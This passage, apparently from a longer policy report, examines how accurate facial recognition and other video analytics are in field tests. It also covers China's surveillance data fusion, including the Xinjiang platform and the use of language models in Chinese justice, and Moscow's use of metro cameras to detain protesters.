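A mugshot is close to ideal for facial recognition because the subject stands about two metres from the lens and looks into it under even light. A street camera usually films moving people from a pole above them, and NIST notes that the vertical angle between face and camera affects most algorithms. Strong sun behind a face leaves it dark, and in poor light the camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs anyone walking. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* argues that software may do well in an airport and badly on a rainy street or in a packed stadium,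 and that its laboratory score will not reveal this.

Masks remove much, but not all, of the information the software needs. In 2020 NIST drew masks onto existing photographs and repeated its one-to-one tests. The best algorithms, which had failed to match about 0.3 percent of pairs of photographs of the same person, now failed on about 5 percent, and many otherwise competent ones failed on 20 to 50 percent. Those algorithms predated the pandemic, and developers have since trained their software on masked faces, so error rates are probably lower today. Pei's claim that a mask or hat makes recognition very hard was more accurate for the cameras of 2020 than for current ones. But a mask worn with sunglasses and a low hat leaves almost nothing to compare.

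The best public measurement of recognition on an ordinary street is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It used video of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. In the summer of 2022 they had walked past police cameras, about ten times each, through real crowds in London and Cardiff. The laboratory ran the video through the Corsight software twice, first with the volunteers' pictures in the watchlist, to measure how often the software recognised them, and then without those pictures, to measure how often it mistook the volunteers for someone else. The other pictures in the watchlist, about 180,000, came from police custody records.

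The laboratory scaled its false alert rates down to an 18,000-picture watchlist, which is closer to what British police use:

| Match threshold | Watchlisted people recognised | False alerts with 18,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 passers-by |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | none seen |

At 55, the rate is about one false match in 100 million comparisons, the lower of the two rates used in the earlier arithmetic. But it is based on only seven false alerts, which came from three people. The formula gives an average, while actual errors are concentrated among people who resemble someone on the list, and the same person may trigger an alert every time he walks to work.

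The demographic pattern from the national database appeared here too at thresholds of 50 and below, where the differences between groups were statistically significant and Black women had the most false alerts. Recognition rates varied much more with conditions than with ethnicity. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 93 percent of watchlisted volunteers at Piccadilly Circus on one day and 84 percent on Oxford Street on another, while the rates for ethnic groups ranged from 88 to 91 percent.

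Even so, the test conditions favoured the software. Every day of filming was sunny. The volunteers did not have to look at the camera, but organisers had asked them not to look down at their phones. Their watchlist photographs were custody-style portraits taken on the same day as the video, whereas a real fugitive's picture may be years old.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge found a much lower recognition rate when they tested Corsight's software during Essex deployments in 2025. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the researchers used 188 actors. At the same threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7 percent of the people on the watchlist, against 89 percent in the laboratory's test. The published accounts of the two studies do not explain the gap. Wrong identifications were extremely rare in both,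 so the system's main weakness on the street seems to be failing to recognise people who are on the watchlist.

### What happens when police use it

Authoritarian governments publish almost nothing about their errors, so the best field evidence comes from Britain. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment of the force's camera vans in London. Between 6 January and 16 October, about 4.6 million faces passed the cameras, by the force's estimates, and the system raised nearly 2,900 alerts. The police confirmed 17 of these as false, or about one for every 270,000 faces. Each face was compared with a watchlist of 15,000 to 19,000 pictures, so about one comparison in five billion produced a false alert.

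The true error rate may be higher, because the force counted about 50 alerts as correct without confirming them. If all of them were wrong, the rate would rise to one in 70,000 faces, which is still low. London uses NEC's software at a threshold of 0.64 and has good reason not to go much lower. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, a 2023 test found that false matches increased at 0.58 and 0.56 and began to fall disproportionately on Black people.

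Other police forces report similar results. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records no false alerts from about 114,000 faces scanned at five deployments in central Manchester from December 2025 to early January 2026. After Essex Police resumed using live facial recognition in April 2026, its cameras scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

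The same record can look superb or merely good, depending on the denominator. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported the London force's false alerts as 0.0003 percent of all faces scanned in the year to September 2025. The South East Londoner put the 2025 rate at 0.56 percent, down from 87.5 percent in 2020. This is presumably a share of alerts, since no system could flag most of the people who walk past it. The second rate is the one that should matter to someone an officer has just stopped, because it measures how often alerts are wrong, and an alert that was very probably wrong in 2020 is very probably right now.

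The BBC also reported that eight of the ten false alerts that year involved Black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. But if 40 percent of the passers-by had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about once in 80 tries. The force's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the racial makeup of the passers-by and the watchlist.

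A bigger gap in field records is that police can count the strangers they stop by mistake, but not the wanted people who walk past unrecognised. A force could eliminate false alerts by setting the threshold so high that the system caught almost nobody. London's railway police came close to this result, though not necessarily because of a high threshold. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that they spent £320,000 and scanned over 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

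Human review does not always correct the software's mistakes. Metropolitan Police officers in London held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false alert, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents. Those documents should have settled the matter quickly, and it is worrying that the officers gave more weight to the alert. Thompson took the force to court and lost. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in the previous year.

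### Following people without a face

Most cameras in a city will not get a clear view of most faces. Police can fill some of the gaps with other kinds of video analytics, but some of these have been tested much more thoroughly than others.

To follow someone from one camera to the next, software makes a template of the whole body, including clothes, build and bags, and looks for a similar template on nearby cameras within a plausible time. The time limit cuts the number of people to compare from a whole city to perhaps a few hundred. If one camera gets a good view of the face, the software can name the person and keep using that name as it matches the body template on other cameras. In tests on public collections of video, researchers found that the method works well while people keep the same clothes on, and much worse after they change. Crowds in similar dark winter coats are also difficult.

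Gait recognition analyses how a person's outline or joints move over several steps. In principle it works from behind and at distances where a face is only a few pixels wide. Shoes, heavy bags, long coats and the camera's angle affect the result, and accuracy generally falls outside the laboratory. To identify someone, police also need an earlier record of that person's walk. A government that issues identity cards has a portrait of almost every adult but no similar collection of walks. For now gait is probably more useful for linking sightings of the same person than for naming a stranger.

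Labelling software describes people, for example as a woman with a backpack, instead of identifying them. Colours and large objects are fairly easy to label, at least in daylight. Some Chinese products also label ethnicity, which is how the algorithms connected to Xinjiang's cameras pick out Uyghurs.

Ethnicity-recognition software would often mislabel people as Uyghur in places where few Uyghurs live. Suppose one in every 1,000 people passing a camera in an eastern city is Uyghur, and the software recognises all of them but also mislabels 2 percent of everyone else. Out of a million passers-by, it would flag 1,000 Uyghurs and almost 20,000 other people. Police who want to harass a minority may still find this useful, because they would have about 21,000 people to check instead of a million.

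Number plates are much easier to read than faces. Governments design them to be legible, every plate is different, and each is already listed in a register. Dirt, glare and steep angles cause misreadings, and one wrong character can point to someone else's car. A plate identifies the vehicle, not the driver. Even so, police used plate readers long before facial recognition was reliable, and the readers work well enough for governments to collect tolls with them.

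Crowd-detection software counts heads or estimates density without needing to identify anyone, and sends an alert when the number passes a limit. Counting becomes less accurate as people block one another from view, but a rough count is enough to alert police when 200 people gather in a square that is usually empty. Police can't tell from the count whether the people are protesting or waiting for a bus, so the officials in Zhangjiang who ordered crowd alarms would still have needed someone to look at the screen.

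Searching by written description has the same limitation as a ranked list of faces, because the software returns the frames that fit best even if none fits well. A search for a woman in a red hat might find hundreds of women in a large city on a cold day. This kind of search probably saves investigators many hours of watching video, especially when they know the time and place, but it doesn't establish who anyone is. Researchers have published many tests of the underlying models on ordinary photographs, but there seem to be no independent tests of the products that Chinese police are buying.

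### Cameras that claim to read the mind

The least tested claims are about what people feel or intend. At a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026, companies said their products could help officers assess a suspect's mental state and level of risk (Zhang, 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*).

The product with the most specific claims in Zhang's report is a device shown by Tiandy, a camera maker from Tianjin. It estimates heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and blood flow for up to six people at once, who have to stand in front of it for about ten seconds. The company recommended it for rooms where detainees wait for interrogation, and said it could warn of a medical emergency. It also advertised alerts for when police break the rules, such as by leaving a detainee unattended or questioning one alone.

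Part of this is plausible. Skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, and a camera can measure the pulse of someone who keeps still in good light. Estimating blood pressure from video is much harder. Tiandy said its results were "more than 90 per cent accurate", which means little unless the company also says how large an error it counts as accurate.

The larger problem is inferring a person's state of mind from physical signs. A person waiting for a police interrogation is likely to have a fast pulse whether guilty or innocent. Facial expressions are no more reliable, since people scowl when they concentrate and smile when they are nervous. Nobody can check a score for hostile intent the way they can check whether two pictures show the same person, so a police department could use a worthless product for years without finding out. Detainees are in danger if an officer treats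 such a score as evidence.

### Whether errors hold a government back

British police have more reason to avoid mistakes than many other governments do. National guidance suggests that a system should raise fewer than one false alert per 1,000 passers-by who are not on the watchlist. Essex Police stopped using its cameras after the Cambridge study found that the software recognised Black people on the watchlist more reliably than others, even though this was not a problem of false accusation. Computer Weekly quoted Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, as saying that a Black offender passing the cameras was more likely to be identified. A Chinese police department seems unlikely to suspend its cameras over such a finding.

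A government that does not mind detaining the wrong person can lower the threshold to catch more of the people it wants, but the laboratory's figures suggest that it would gain little. If a million people passed Corsight's cameras in a day, and 1,000 of them were on an 18,000-picture watchlist, the software would find 893 of the 1,000 at a threshold of 55 and raise about 175 false alerts. At a threshold of 45, it would find 938 and raise about 1,200 false alerts. The police would stop about 23 more of the wrong people for each extra wanted person they found.

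Those stops take up officers' time, which matters even to a ruthless police force. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese police agencies which bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs. This would leave them more people to check matches on a screen but fewer to act on them in the street. Every wrong arrest also leaves the right person free, so even police who don't care about the innocent have a reason to avoid it.

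Errors limit police less when they search after the event. An investigator can review 20 possible matches for a face in a protest photograph in a few minutes, and no officer has to go out until one looks promising. If three remain plausible, a government without independent courts can question all three. These searches suit an authoritarian state better than live alerts do, because its staff can take their time and its suspects have few ways to object.

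Missed faces are a more serious obstacle than false matches, but a dense network of cameras reduces the problem. If each camera recognised half of the wanted people who passed it, and each miss was pure chance, only about 3 percent would get past five cameras unrecognised. More would in practice, because an old photograph or a low hat defeats all five cameras in the same way. Adding cameras also means that each innocent person's face is compared more often, which produces more false alerts.

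Some errors never lead to a stop. The National Physical Laboratory notes that a false match can record someone on a watchlist as being at a place he never visited. In London an officer would normally check the alert within minutes, but in a system that stores every sighting, the false one could stay in his file unnoticed, perhaps as evidence that he attended a protest. He could not challenge an entry he did not know about, and the police would have little reason to look for the mistake.

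Police can correct many of these errors without better cameras. They can limit a search to people who live nearby, or check whether a suspect's phone was on the same street at the same time. Either step would eliminate most lookalikes, but only if the police have access to the necessary address or phone location records.

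## How far China has joined its camera records to other data

Police learn much more from a camera sighting once they can connect it to a name, address, phone and family. Data fusion means joining records from different sources into one file on each person. China took it furthest in Xinjiang, where a police platform combined camera sightings with phone data, petrol purchases and electricity readings, and sent officers to question the people it flagged. Evidence from the rest of the country is thinner. It shows police forces buying and building similar systems, but does not show that China keeps a single national file on each person.

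### From scattered records to one file

Most of the records exist before the police ask for them. Railways log who bought each ticket, hotels register their guests, and power companies read meters. Cameras, plate readers and checkpoints add locations and times.

The software then has to work out which records belong to the same person. This is fairly easy in China because people need a national identity card for many public and private services, and the card's number appears in the resulting records. A street camera doesn't capture that number, so the software has to find it by comparing the face with stored identity photographs or by looking up a car's plate in the vehicle register. Either method can identify the wrong person, such as a lookalike or the owner of a borrowed car.

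Phones that pass a roadside sensor are harder to link to people, because the sensor records a device's address but not who owns it. Software can still identify the owner by finding which phone repeatedly appears alongside the same person. Suppose a camera recognises a woman while a sensor beside it detects her phone and 49 others. If each of the others has a one in 20 chance of also passing the next camera when she does, two or three of them will remain. After a third camera, the expected number of strangers' phones falls to about 0.12, so hers is probably the only one left. The method fails for couples who commute together, and many newer phones change the address they broadcast to prevent this kind of tracking.

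Once the records share an identity number, the software can assemble a file showing where someone lives, which car and phone they use, and whom they travel with. It checks the file against alert rules and notifies the police of any match. A rule may simply flag any car driven by someone other than its owner, or it may use a risk score from a model trained on past cases. An officer then visits the person, asks questions and enters the answers in the file, where they can trigger later alerts.

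### One resident's day

Imagine an accountant, Chen Li, who lives in a city whose police have joined their camera records to all their other data. At 7.40 a camera at the gate of her housing compound recognises her. That match alone is uncertain, but her phone is in the same street, which makes a mistake unlikely.

At 8.10 a plate reader on the ring road records her brother's car. Her phone is moving along the same route at the same speed and his is at home, so the software attributes the journey to her, although the plate alone would suggest that he was driving.

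At 12.30 she pays for lunch with an app. The payment shows where she ate and what it cost, but not who she ate with, because only one person paid. A camera at the restaurant door shows that she arrived with two other people. Facial recognition identifies one as a man who has repeatedly gone to Beijing to petition the government about seized land. At 3 p.m. she buys a train ticket to Beijing for the next morning, the only record that day of something she plans to do.

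None of these records alone would give the police much reason to bother her, but together they satisfy a rule that reports anyone who meets a known petitioner and then books a trip to the capital. An officer knocks on her door that evening. The police can't tell from the file whether she is going to a protest or a wedding, because nobody recorded what the three of them said at lunch. If the restaurant camera mistook a stranger for the petitioner, the file will still look convincing because every other entry is correct.

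### What fed the Xinjiang platform

Police in Xinjiang did much of this through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which was built by China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor. In March 2016 the company announced a contract for a program that would collate data on citizens' everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism.

The campaign group Human Rights Watch published the most detailed account of the platform, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, in 2019. By then the Chinese government was holding up to a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in what it called political education camps, according to estimates the group considered credible.

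Cameras, some of them with facial recognition, were only one of the platform's many sources of data, and not the most intrusive. It also received data from sensors that logged nearby phones and computers, from checkpoints, and from the visitor desks of housing estates and schools. Petrol stations read each car's plate and made drivers swipe their identity cards. The platform also used electricity readings and, apparently, records of parcel deliveries. Officials collected the rest in person. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 of them to visit and monitor households, and their forms asked for details such as height, blood type, car colour and religious status.

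Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officers used to communicate with the platform, and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The menus, forms and source code showed what officers had to ask and record. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so the central system remained "largely a black box" to them. Their work is strong evidence of police instructions in late 2017, when the developers released that version of the app, but much weaker evidence of how the central software chose people.

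The app sent officers on what it called investigative missions. These are some of the alerts that led to one:

| Alert | Apparent source | What the officer had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual electricity use | Meter readings | Whether the household had new appliances, was renovating, or owned tools with no domestic use |
| Driver is not the car's owner | Plate and identity card at a petrol station | Why someone else was using the car |
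| Phone has gone "off-grid" | Phone tracking | Why the system had lost the phone |
| Person has stayed abroad "too long" | Travel records | Where they went, why, and whom they knew there |
| Relative has a new phone number | Phone and family records | Why the relative had opened the account |

The app treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many of the VPNs that people use to get around censorship. It also logged officials' locations when they used it to file information, and scored them on how well they completed their tasks.

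Checkpoints let the police act on the files immediately. The platform could recognise people there by identity card, face or phone, and some gates secretly collected phone identifiers. The app's code contained three responses to a match: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them at once. A man whom the researchers call Alim spent several weeks in police detention and then moved around freely for a week, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Officers told him that they updated the list every day and that he should avoid public places.

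### From a flag to a camp

Being flagged by the platform could lead to detention. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, apparently last edited in late 2018, which lists the date of each detention and a short reason. The platform had flagged most of the detainees for their relationships or communications, or for travelling or staying with someone the authorities distrusted.

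One woman's entry includes the phrase "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the list records their length to the second. The researchers called the number and reached her sister.

The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the detentions, but accused none of these people of committing or planning violence. Roughly four in five of them were on the list because a relative had shared banned material or been detained for such an offence.

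Officials weighed a flag with other information before deciding whether to detain someone, and neither prosecutors nor courts appear to have had any part in this. An official who had done this work told Human Rights Watch that at first the police took away anyone an evaluator marked as suspicious. Later, the official said, each area had a quota for arrests, and the police began detaining people more or less at random, including drunks and people who argued with their neighbours.

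The same official said the checks became less thorough because officers had far more alerts than they could investigate. They began asking leading questions. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in his fields and, if he said yes, record that everything was fine.

Ryan and colleagues, by contrast, report that early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow it without question. Both accounts could be true, because an officer who must answer every alert can comply most easily by just filling in the form, and a supervisor who sees only the form can't tell whether the officer made the check.

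### How much the software decided

Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform appeared to run on simple conditional rules, such as an instruction to investigate if a car's driver is not its registered owner, although Chinese officials described it as sophisticated and precise. Machine learning helped identify people and vehicles from camera images of faces and license plates, but a simple rule was enough to treat a call from abroad as suspicious. The researchers could not establish whether the central system also used more advanced analysis.

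The software probably determined whom officials looked at, because no police force could have compared every resident's calls, petrol purchases and electricity bills by hand. The software also let officers enforce different travel limits for each person, using a list that changed daily.

The scale of the detentions had other causes. Party leaders wanted as many "untrustworthy" people as possible in the camps, and official documents repeated that those who ought to be taken should be taken. If the quotas worked as the official described, they required arrests whether or not the platform had flagged anyone. The campaign would probably have filled the camps without the platform, though with a somewhat different set of people. If there had been no campaign, the same alerts might have led to little more than questioning about matters such as electricity bills.

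The Aksu list cannot show what share of all detainees the software picked out. It is titled "List of IJOP Trainees", after the platform's initials, so people the police found in other ways were presumably on other lists. Some of the information also did not come from sensors. One man's entry records that he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s, which the police could have learned only from old files or people. Few of the reasons on the list would have required a street camera. In Xinjiang, cameras seem to have mattered more for controlling where people went than for deciding whom to detain.

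By 2018 and 2019 officials were also using the platform's joined records to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief. In Turpan they used the platform to choose politically reliable people for a scheme that sent Uyghurs to work in distant factories, often under coercion.

### A national system that keeps being built

The contractor that built the Xinjiang platform also built a system of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, for 281 million renminbi (about $43 million), according to a January 2020 procurement document that Human Rights Watch found. Ningxia has a large population of Hui Muslims. It is not clear how the police use the system.

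The menus in the Xinjiang app are a clue that the original platform was not connected to the rest of the country. When an officer investigated a missing person, one of the possible answers was that the person had left Xinjiang, which a platform with access to other provinces' records should have been able to show. For a missing identity card, the possible answers included criminal detention and political education, so the platform apparently could lack records of people the same government had detained.

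That was in 2017, and the central government had been trying to join its police records since about 2000, when it launched the Golden Shield programme. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) described a continuing effort to link surveillance across the country with personal information from public records. Human Rights Watch's *China Police Big Data Systems Violate Privacy, Target Dissent* (2017) reported on another project, Police Cloud, and on officials' hopes of connecting databases across departments, levels of government and private companies. The blogger netaskari, in *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters*, also dates a major push to 2017, when the "notoriously fragmented" provincial police bureaus came under pressure to consolidate their data.

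The latest assessment suggests that the fragmentation persists. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (2026), published by the research institute RAND on 30 November, Jake Rinaldi and Shanshan Mei argue that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the agencies that carry it out. They call the party's use of AI "a workaround, not a restructuring". The platforms are supposed to give the centre a better view of what happens at lower levels. Local agencies would presumably keep their own budgets, databases and rivalries, while the software collects the data they send.

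Rinaldi and Mei also warn that the programme may create new vulnerabilities while trying to remove old ones. False data could be one of them. In Xinjiang, officers invented answers that filled the platform with reassuring records, and such records do more harm when the leadership relies heavily on the platform.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, identifies another weakness. In software that predicts threats, as in face matching, settings that reduce false alarms also increase misses. Punishing harmless people causes a backlash, so the essay predicts that rulers will alternate between strict and loose settings. Joining more data does not remove this tradeoff, but it can make both errors rarer, so the essay may overstate how much the tradeoff constrains a government.

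Some writers think China has already solved the problem of integrating its data. *El estado de vigilancia impulsado por la IA de China* (2026), an essay in the Journal of Democracy's Spanish edition, argues that AI has made it possible to integrate data on a massive scale, and that language models are taking over the work of officers who direct police units. An essay on the website of DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, describes police in command centres watching screens of combined data much as drone pilots do. It still describes the unpredictability of China's enormous population as the Communist Party's main weakness.

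These views conflict less than they seem to if they describe different levels of government. A city can bring its own camera feeds together in one room while the next province can see none of them. Even cities have a lot left to connect. In 2026, the Changning police sought to buy a connection to cameras they had not built themselves. For the country as a whole, Rinaldi and Mei's account fits the purchasing records better.

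Sania and colleagues found that a fragmented system can escape oversight because responsibility is spread among so many organisations, so fragmentation does not necessarily protect people. For example, a man wrongly put on a list in one district may not know which of five agencies put him there.

### Language models in police stations, courts and prisons

Beijing Review describes AI as "deeply embedded" in China's public security. Ryan and colleagues collected many examples from the justice system, but some show far more than others about what officials do with the software.

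The best evidence comes from a Shanghai system called 206, which combines data from the police, prosecutors and courts. Two academics with inside access to the system and data from 2018 to 2021 confirmed that decisions on arrest, bail and surveillance at home drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors gave defendants the final recommendation but not the data or methods behind it. This shows that the system was used, though it went into service before the current generation of language models.

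Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023, and added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in March 2025. A prosecutor who prefers probation when the case-handling system recommends prison has to explain why and complete an approval form. Agreeing with the software is less work, which probably matters more than any official assurance that the software is only an aid. Defendants can expect little help from the courts, which acquitted just 418 people nationwide in 2024.

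The evidence on policing is weaker. In February 2025 the police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu, announced on social media that their DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles, using video and other sensors. DeepSeek had released its best-known model only the month before, so the police had little time to find out how well it worked. Pudong, the Shanghai district with one of the most prominent city-wide data platforms, had announced no use of language models when Ryan and colleagues published their report in December 2025. They judged that such platforms across China were still at a fairly early stage in using generative AI.

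Joining records is much easier in prisons, because one authority owns all the cameras and the people they film can't leave. Fujian province's prison bureau said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to connect each prisoner's communications, family background and risk assessments, and to predict trends. This is the bureau's own account of its project, and nobody outside it seems to have checked the predictions.

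Sales figures and tenders show even less about daily practice. The technology company iFlyTek had installed its language model in 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, by October 2024, but those figures don't measure how often judges use it. Jiangsu's tender for a better case-handling system, published that December, shows only what prosecutors wanted to buy.

Patents are weaker evidence still, since an inventor can file one without a working product. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) found that institutions across China had proposed feeding street cameras, satellites, noise sensors, social media posts and reports from social services into models that would help predict crime. One patent describes software that would flag incidents as they begin and learn from footage of any it missed.

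Much of what the police know is in interview notes and incident reports, which older software could store but not easily compare with a list of camera sightings. Language models could help because they can extract names, places and relationships from thousands of reports, though they may also connect two people who merely share a name. According to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, officials still make most public security decisions, but algorithms increasingly offer them options.

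### Rules that leave the police room

In 2025 China introduced two sets of national rules that cover much of this equipment. The State Council's regulation on public security video systems took effect on 1 April. It bans cameras in places such as hotel rooms, dormitories and toilets, and requires signs where cameras film the public. Operators must keep footage for at least 30 days, then delete it once it has served its purpose. State agencies can view and copy footage to enforce the law or respond to emergencies, if they follow legal procedures and take no more than their duties require.

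The internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, wrote the rules on facial recognition that took effect on 1 June. An organisation must have a specific purpose and a real need for the technology, and generally has to offer people another way to identify themselves. It must normally keep face data inside the recognition device instead of sending it over the internet, and must register with the authorities once it holds the faces of 100,000 people.

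These limits could help someone whose landlord wants to scan faces at the front door, but they restrict the police much less. Facial recognition is allowed in public places where public security requires it, which covers most of what the police would want it for. The ban on sending face data elsewhere does not apply where other laws permit it. China's 2021 privacy law already lets state agencies process personal data without consent when their legal duties require it, and without notifying people if doing so would obstruct those duties.

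No independent court or regulator can hold the police to the remaining conditions. Many of the practices in Xinjiang already appeared to violate Chinese law, as Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2019, but the police continued them.

### What a national link would look like

A national watchlist is much easier to build than a national file on everyone. The ministry can send a list of names and faces to every city without moving any footage, and each city can report back when it finds someone on the list. Pei claims that the Shanghai police can locate a traveller from Beijing as soon as the traveller's phone comes on. This does not prove that a national file exists, because the police could also do it with a shared list or a phone company's records.

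Evidence of a national connection would be stronger if an officer in Chengdu could enter the identity number of someone not on any watchlist and see last month's camera sightings from Harbin without asking anyone there. A leaked manual, a screenshot with real data or a court file could reveal such a search. One case would prove that the connection exists, but only usage logs from several provinces would show that officers use it routinely.

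Acceptance reports from finished contracts would be more useful than further tenders, because they should record whether the connection worked and how many cameras it reached. If districts keep buying links to cameras in neighbouring districts, a complete national system is unlikely. A newer copy of the Xinjiang app would also help. If it no longer required officers to report that a missing person had left the region, the platform could probably detect this without them.

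## How Hong Kong, Russia and Iran use cameras against opponents

Police can use cameras against opponents without linked records like Xinjiang's. Moscow's police needed little more than a list of faces, cameras in the metro and officers at the stations. Iran has relied more on number plates and on citizens reporting one another, and has used both mainly to make women cover their hair. Hong Kong's police switched on facial recognition only in November 2026, so much less is known about how they have used it than about how they could.

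### Moscow: finding people after a protest

Moscow began testing facial recognition on its street cameras in 2017, and within a few years the city had roughly 200,000 cameras. Sania and colleagues describe Sfera, the metro's facial recognition system, as a modernisation project that was supposed to speed up fare payment. The police can use it to recognise passengers whether or not they choose to pay with their faces. Sfera also draws on passport records and on databases from public services and local government. Its developers trained it partly on data from a doxxing app, which exposes people's identities online.

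Russian police were already tracking down protesters after the event in 2018, when OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, counted 219 such detentions across 39 regions, usually of one or two people per event. The police went much further after a rally in April 2021 in support of Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader. In Moscow they let the crowd gather, arrested few people and used no violence, so the authorities seemed to have decided to tolerate the rally. A few days later officers began visiting participants, and detentions and trials followed.

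Arresting protesters later spares a government the pictures of officers dragging people into vans, and lets it choose whom to punish. But a late arrest does not prove that software identified anyone, and neither do the home visits after China's lockdown protests. In the case files, OVD-Info found at least one Moscow protester whom police had detained based on a photo and a video that both showed him in a medical mask. Either software trained on masked faces or an officer who knew him could have identified him.

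Nikolay Glukhin's case is the best documented. In August 2019 he rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing prison for peaceful protest. Police found pictures of the journey on the messaging app Telegram and arrested Glukhin in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about $300, for failing to give notice of a demonstration.

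Glukhin argued that the police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him and then to catch him. He could not prove it because Russian law did not require the police to record such searches. But in *Glukhin v. Russia*, decided on 4 July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights accepted his account because the Russian government had not clearly denied using the technology and had not otherwise explained how the police found him so quickly. The judges ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

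The ruling had little practical force because Russia had ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. The court could still judge earlier events, but it could not make Moscow comply. The judges' reasoning matters more for anyone trying to establish what police do with these systems. If police keep no record of their searches, requiring such a record as proof makes it impossible to prove that a search took place.

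### Moscow: stopping people beforehand

In 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Moscow police began using the metro cameras to stop people who had not done anything. They stopped at least 141 people this way that year, according to OVD-Info's data. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* dates 37 of the detentions to Victory Day, on 9 May, and 43 to Russia Day, on 12 June. Police made others when anti-war feeling was high, such as after the government announced a mass draft in September.

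OVD-Info describes these detentions as preventive, aimed at people who might protest on a holiday or another "dangerous" day, whether or not anyone had planned a demonstration. Sania and colleagues are therefore not quite right that these people were detained for taking part in protests. In some cases, though, the police admitted listing someone because of an earlier prosecution under the article used to punish people who organise or join protests. So a person fined under that article could be stopped years later while taking the metro to work and held for several hours in a police station.

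Officers at the stations often knew little about why the system had flagged someone. Police stopped Pyotr Ivanov, a reporter for the news outlet SOTA, on Russia Day although he had no criminal record or unpaid fines and had not joined any recent protest. The officers could tell him only that Sfera had flagged him, according to the International Press Institute, a press freedom group. They let him go after several hours without explaining why they had held him. SOTA traced the photograph in the system to its own Telegram channel, where it had reported his release after police detained him while he was covering an anti-war demonstration in St Petersburg.

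Someone must have put that photograph on the list, but the officers who stopped Ivanov didn't need to know who or why. This division of labour may be the most important change the cameras made. Before Sfera, a policeman at a turnstile could pick out an activist only if he knew the face. With it, a small office could choose the targets and any officer in the metro could arrest them.

On Russia Day, officers told some activists that they were on a "Russia Day bulletin", which meant that police would detain them in any case, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022). Police released several of them without charge. This makes sense if the purpose was to keep them off the streets that day, since a conviction would add work without helping to do that.

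The evidence that facial recognition led to these stops is strong but indirect. Reuters reporters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and all but one had understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them. Dunya News' version of the investigation, *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, reports that at least 14 said officials mentioned Sfera. So many officers probably did not all invent the same explanation. Global Voices also reports that the authorities confirmed entering rally participants' biometrics into the system.

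The total of 141 is less certain. OVD-Info can count only the people it hears about, so the true figure could well be higher. But cameras did not lead to every holiday arrest in the metro. OVD-Info counted 33 activists and journalists detained there on Russia's Flag Day in August 2022, and The Moscow Times' *Dozens of Moscow Metro Passengers Detained on Russia Flag Day* (2022) reports that the technology had flagged only some of them.

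Either way, the number is tiny for a metro that carries millions of passengers a day. The police acted on very few matches, mostly on days they had chosen in advance, which also kept the work manageable. An officer had to be near the right station when an alert came in, walk the passenger to a police room and guard him, sometimes for hours. A police force could not do this to everyone who had ever attended a rally.

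### No limits on the police, and more places to look

Russia's 2022 law on biometric data did not prevent this. According to Sania and colleagues, its restrictions on handling, keeping and transferring the data do not apply to intelligence, national security or law enforcement. By the end of 2022, detainees had filed 18 lawsuits, all with OVD-Info's help, asking courts to declare the metro detentions unlawful. They had to sue in the courts of the state that had detained them, and they could not appeal to the European Court of Human Rights over arrests made after Russia left the European Convention.

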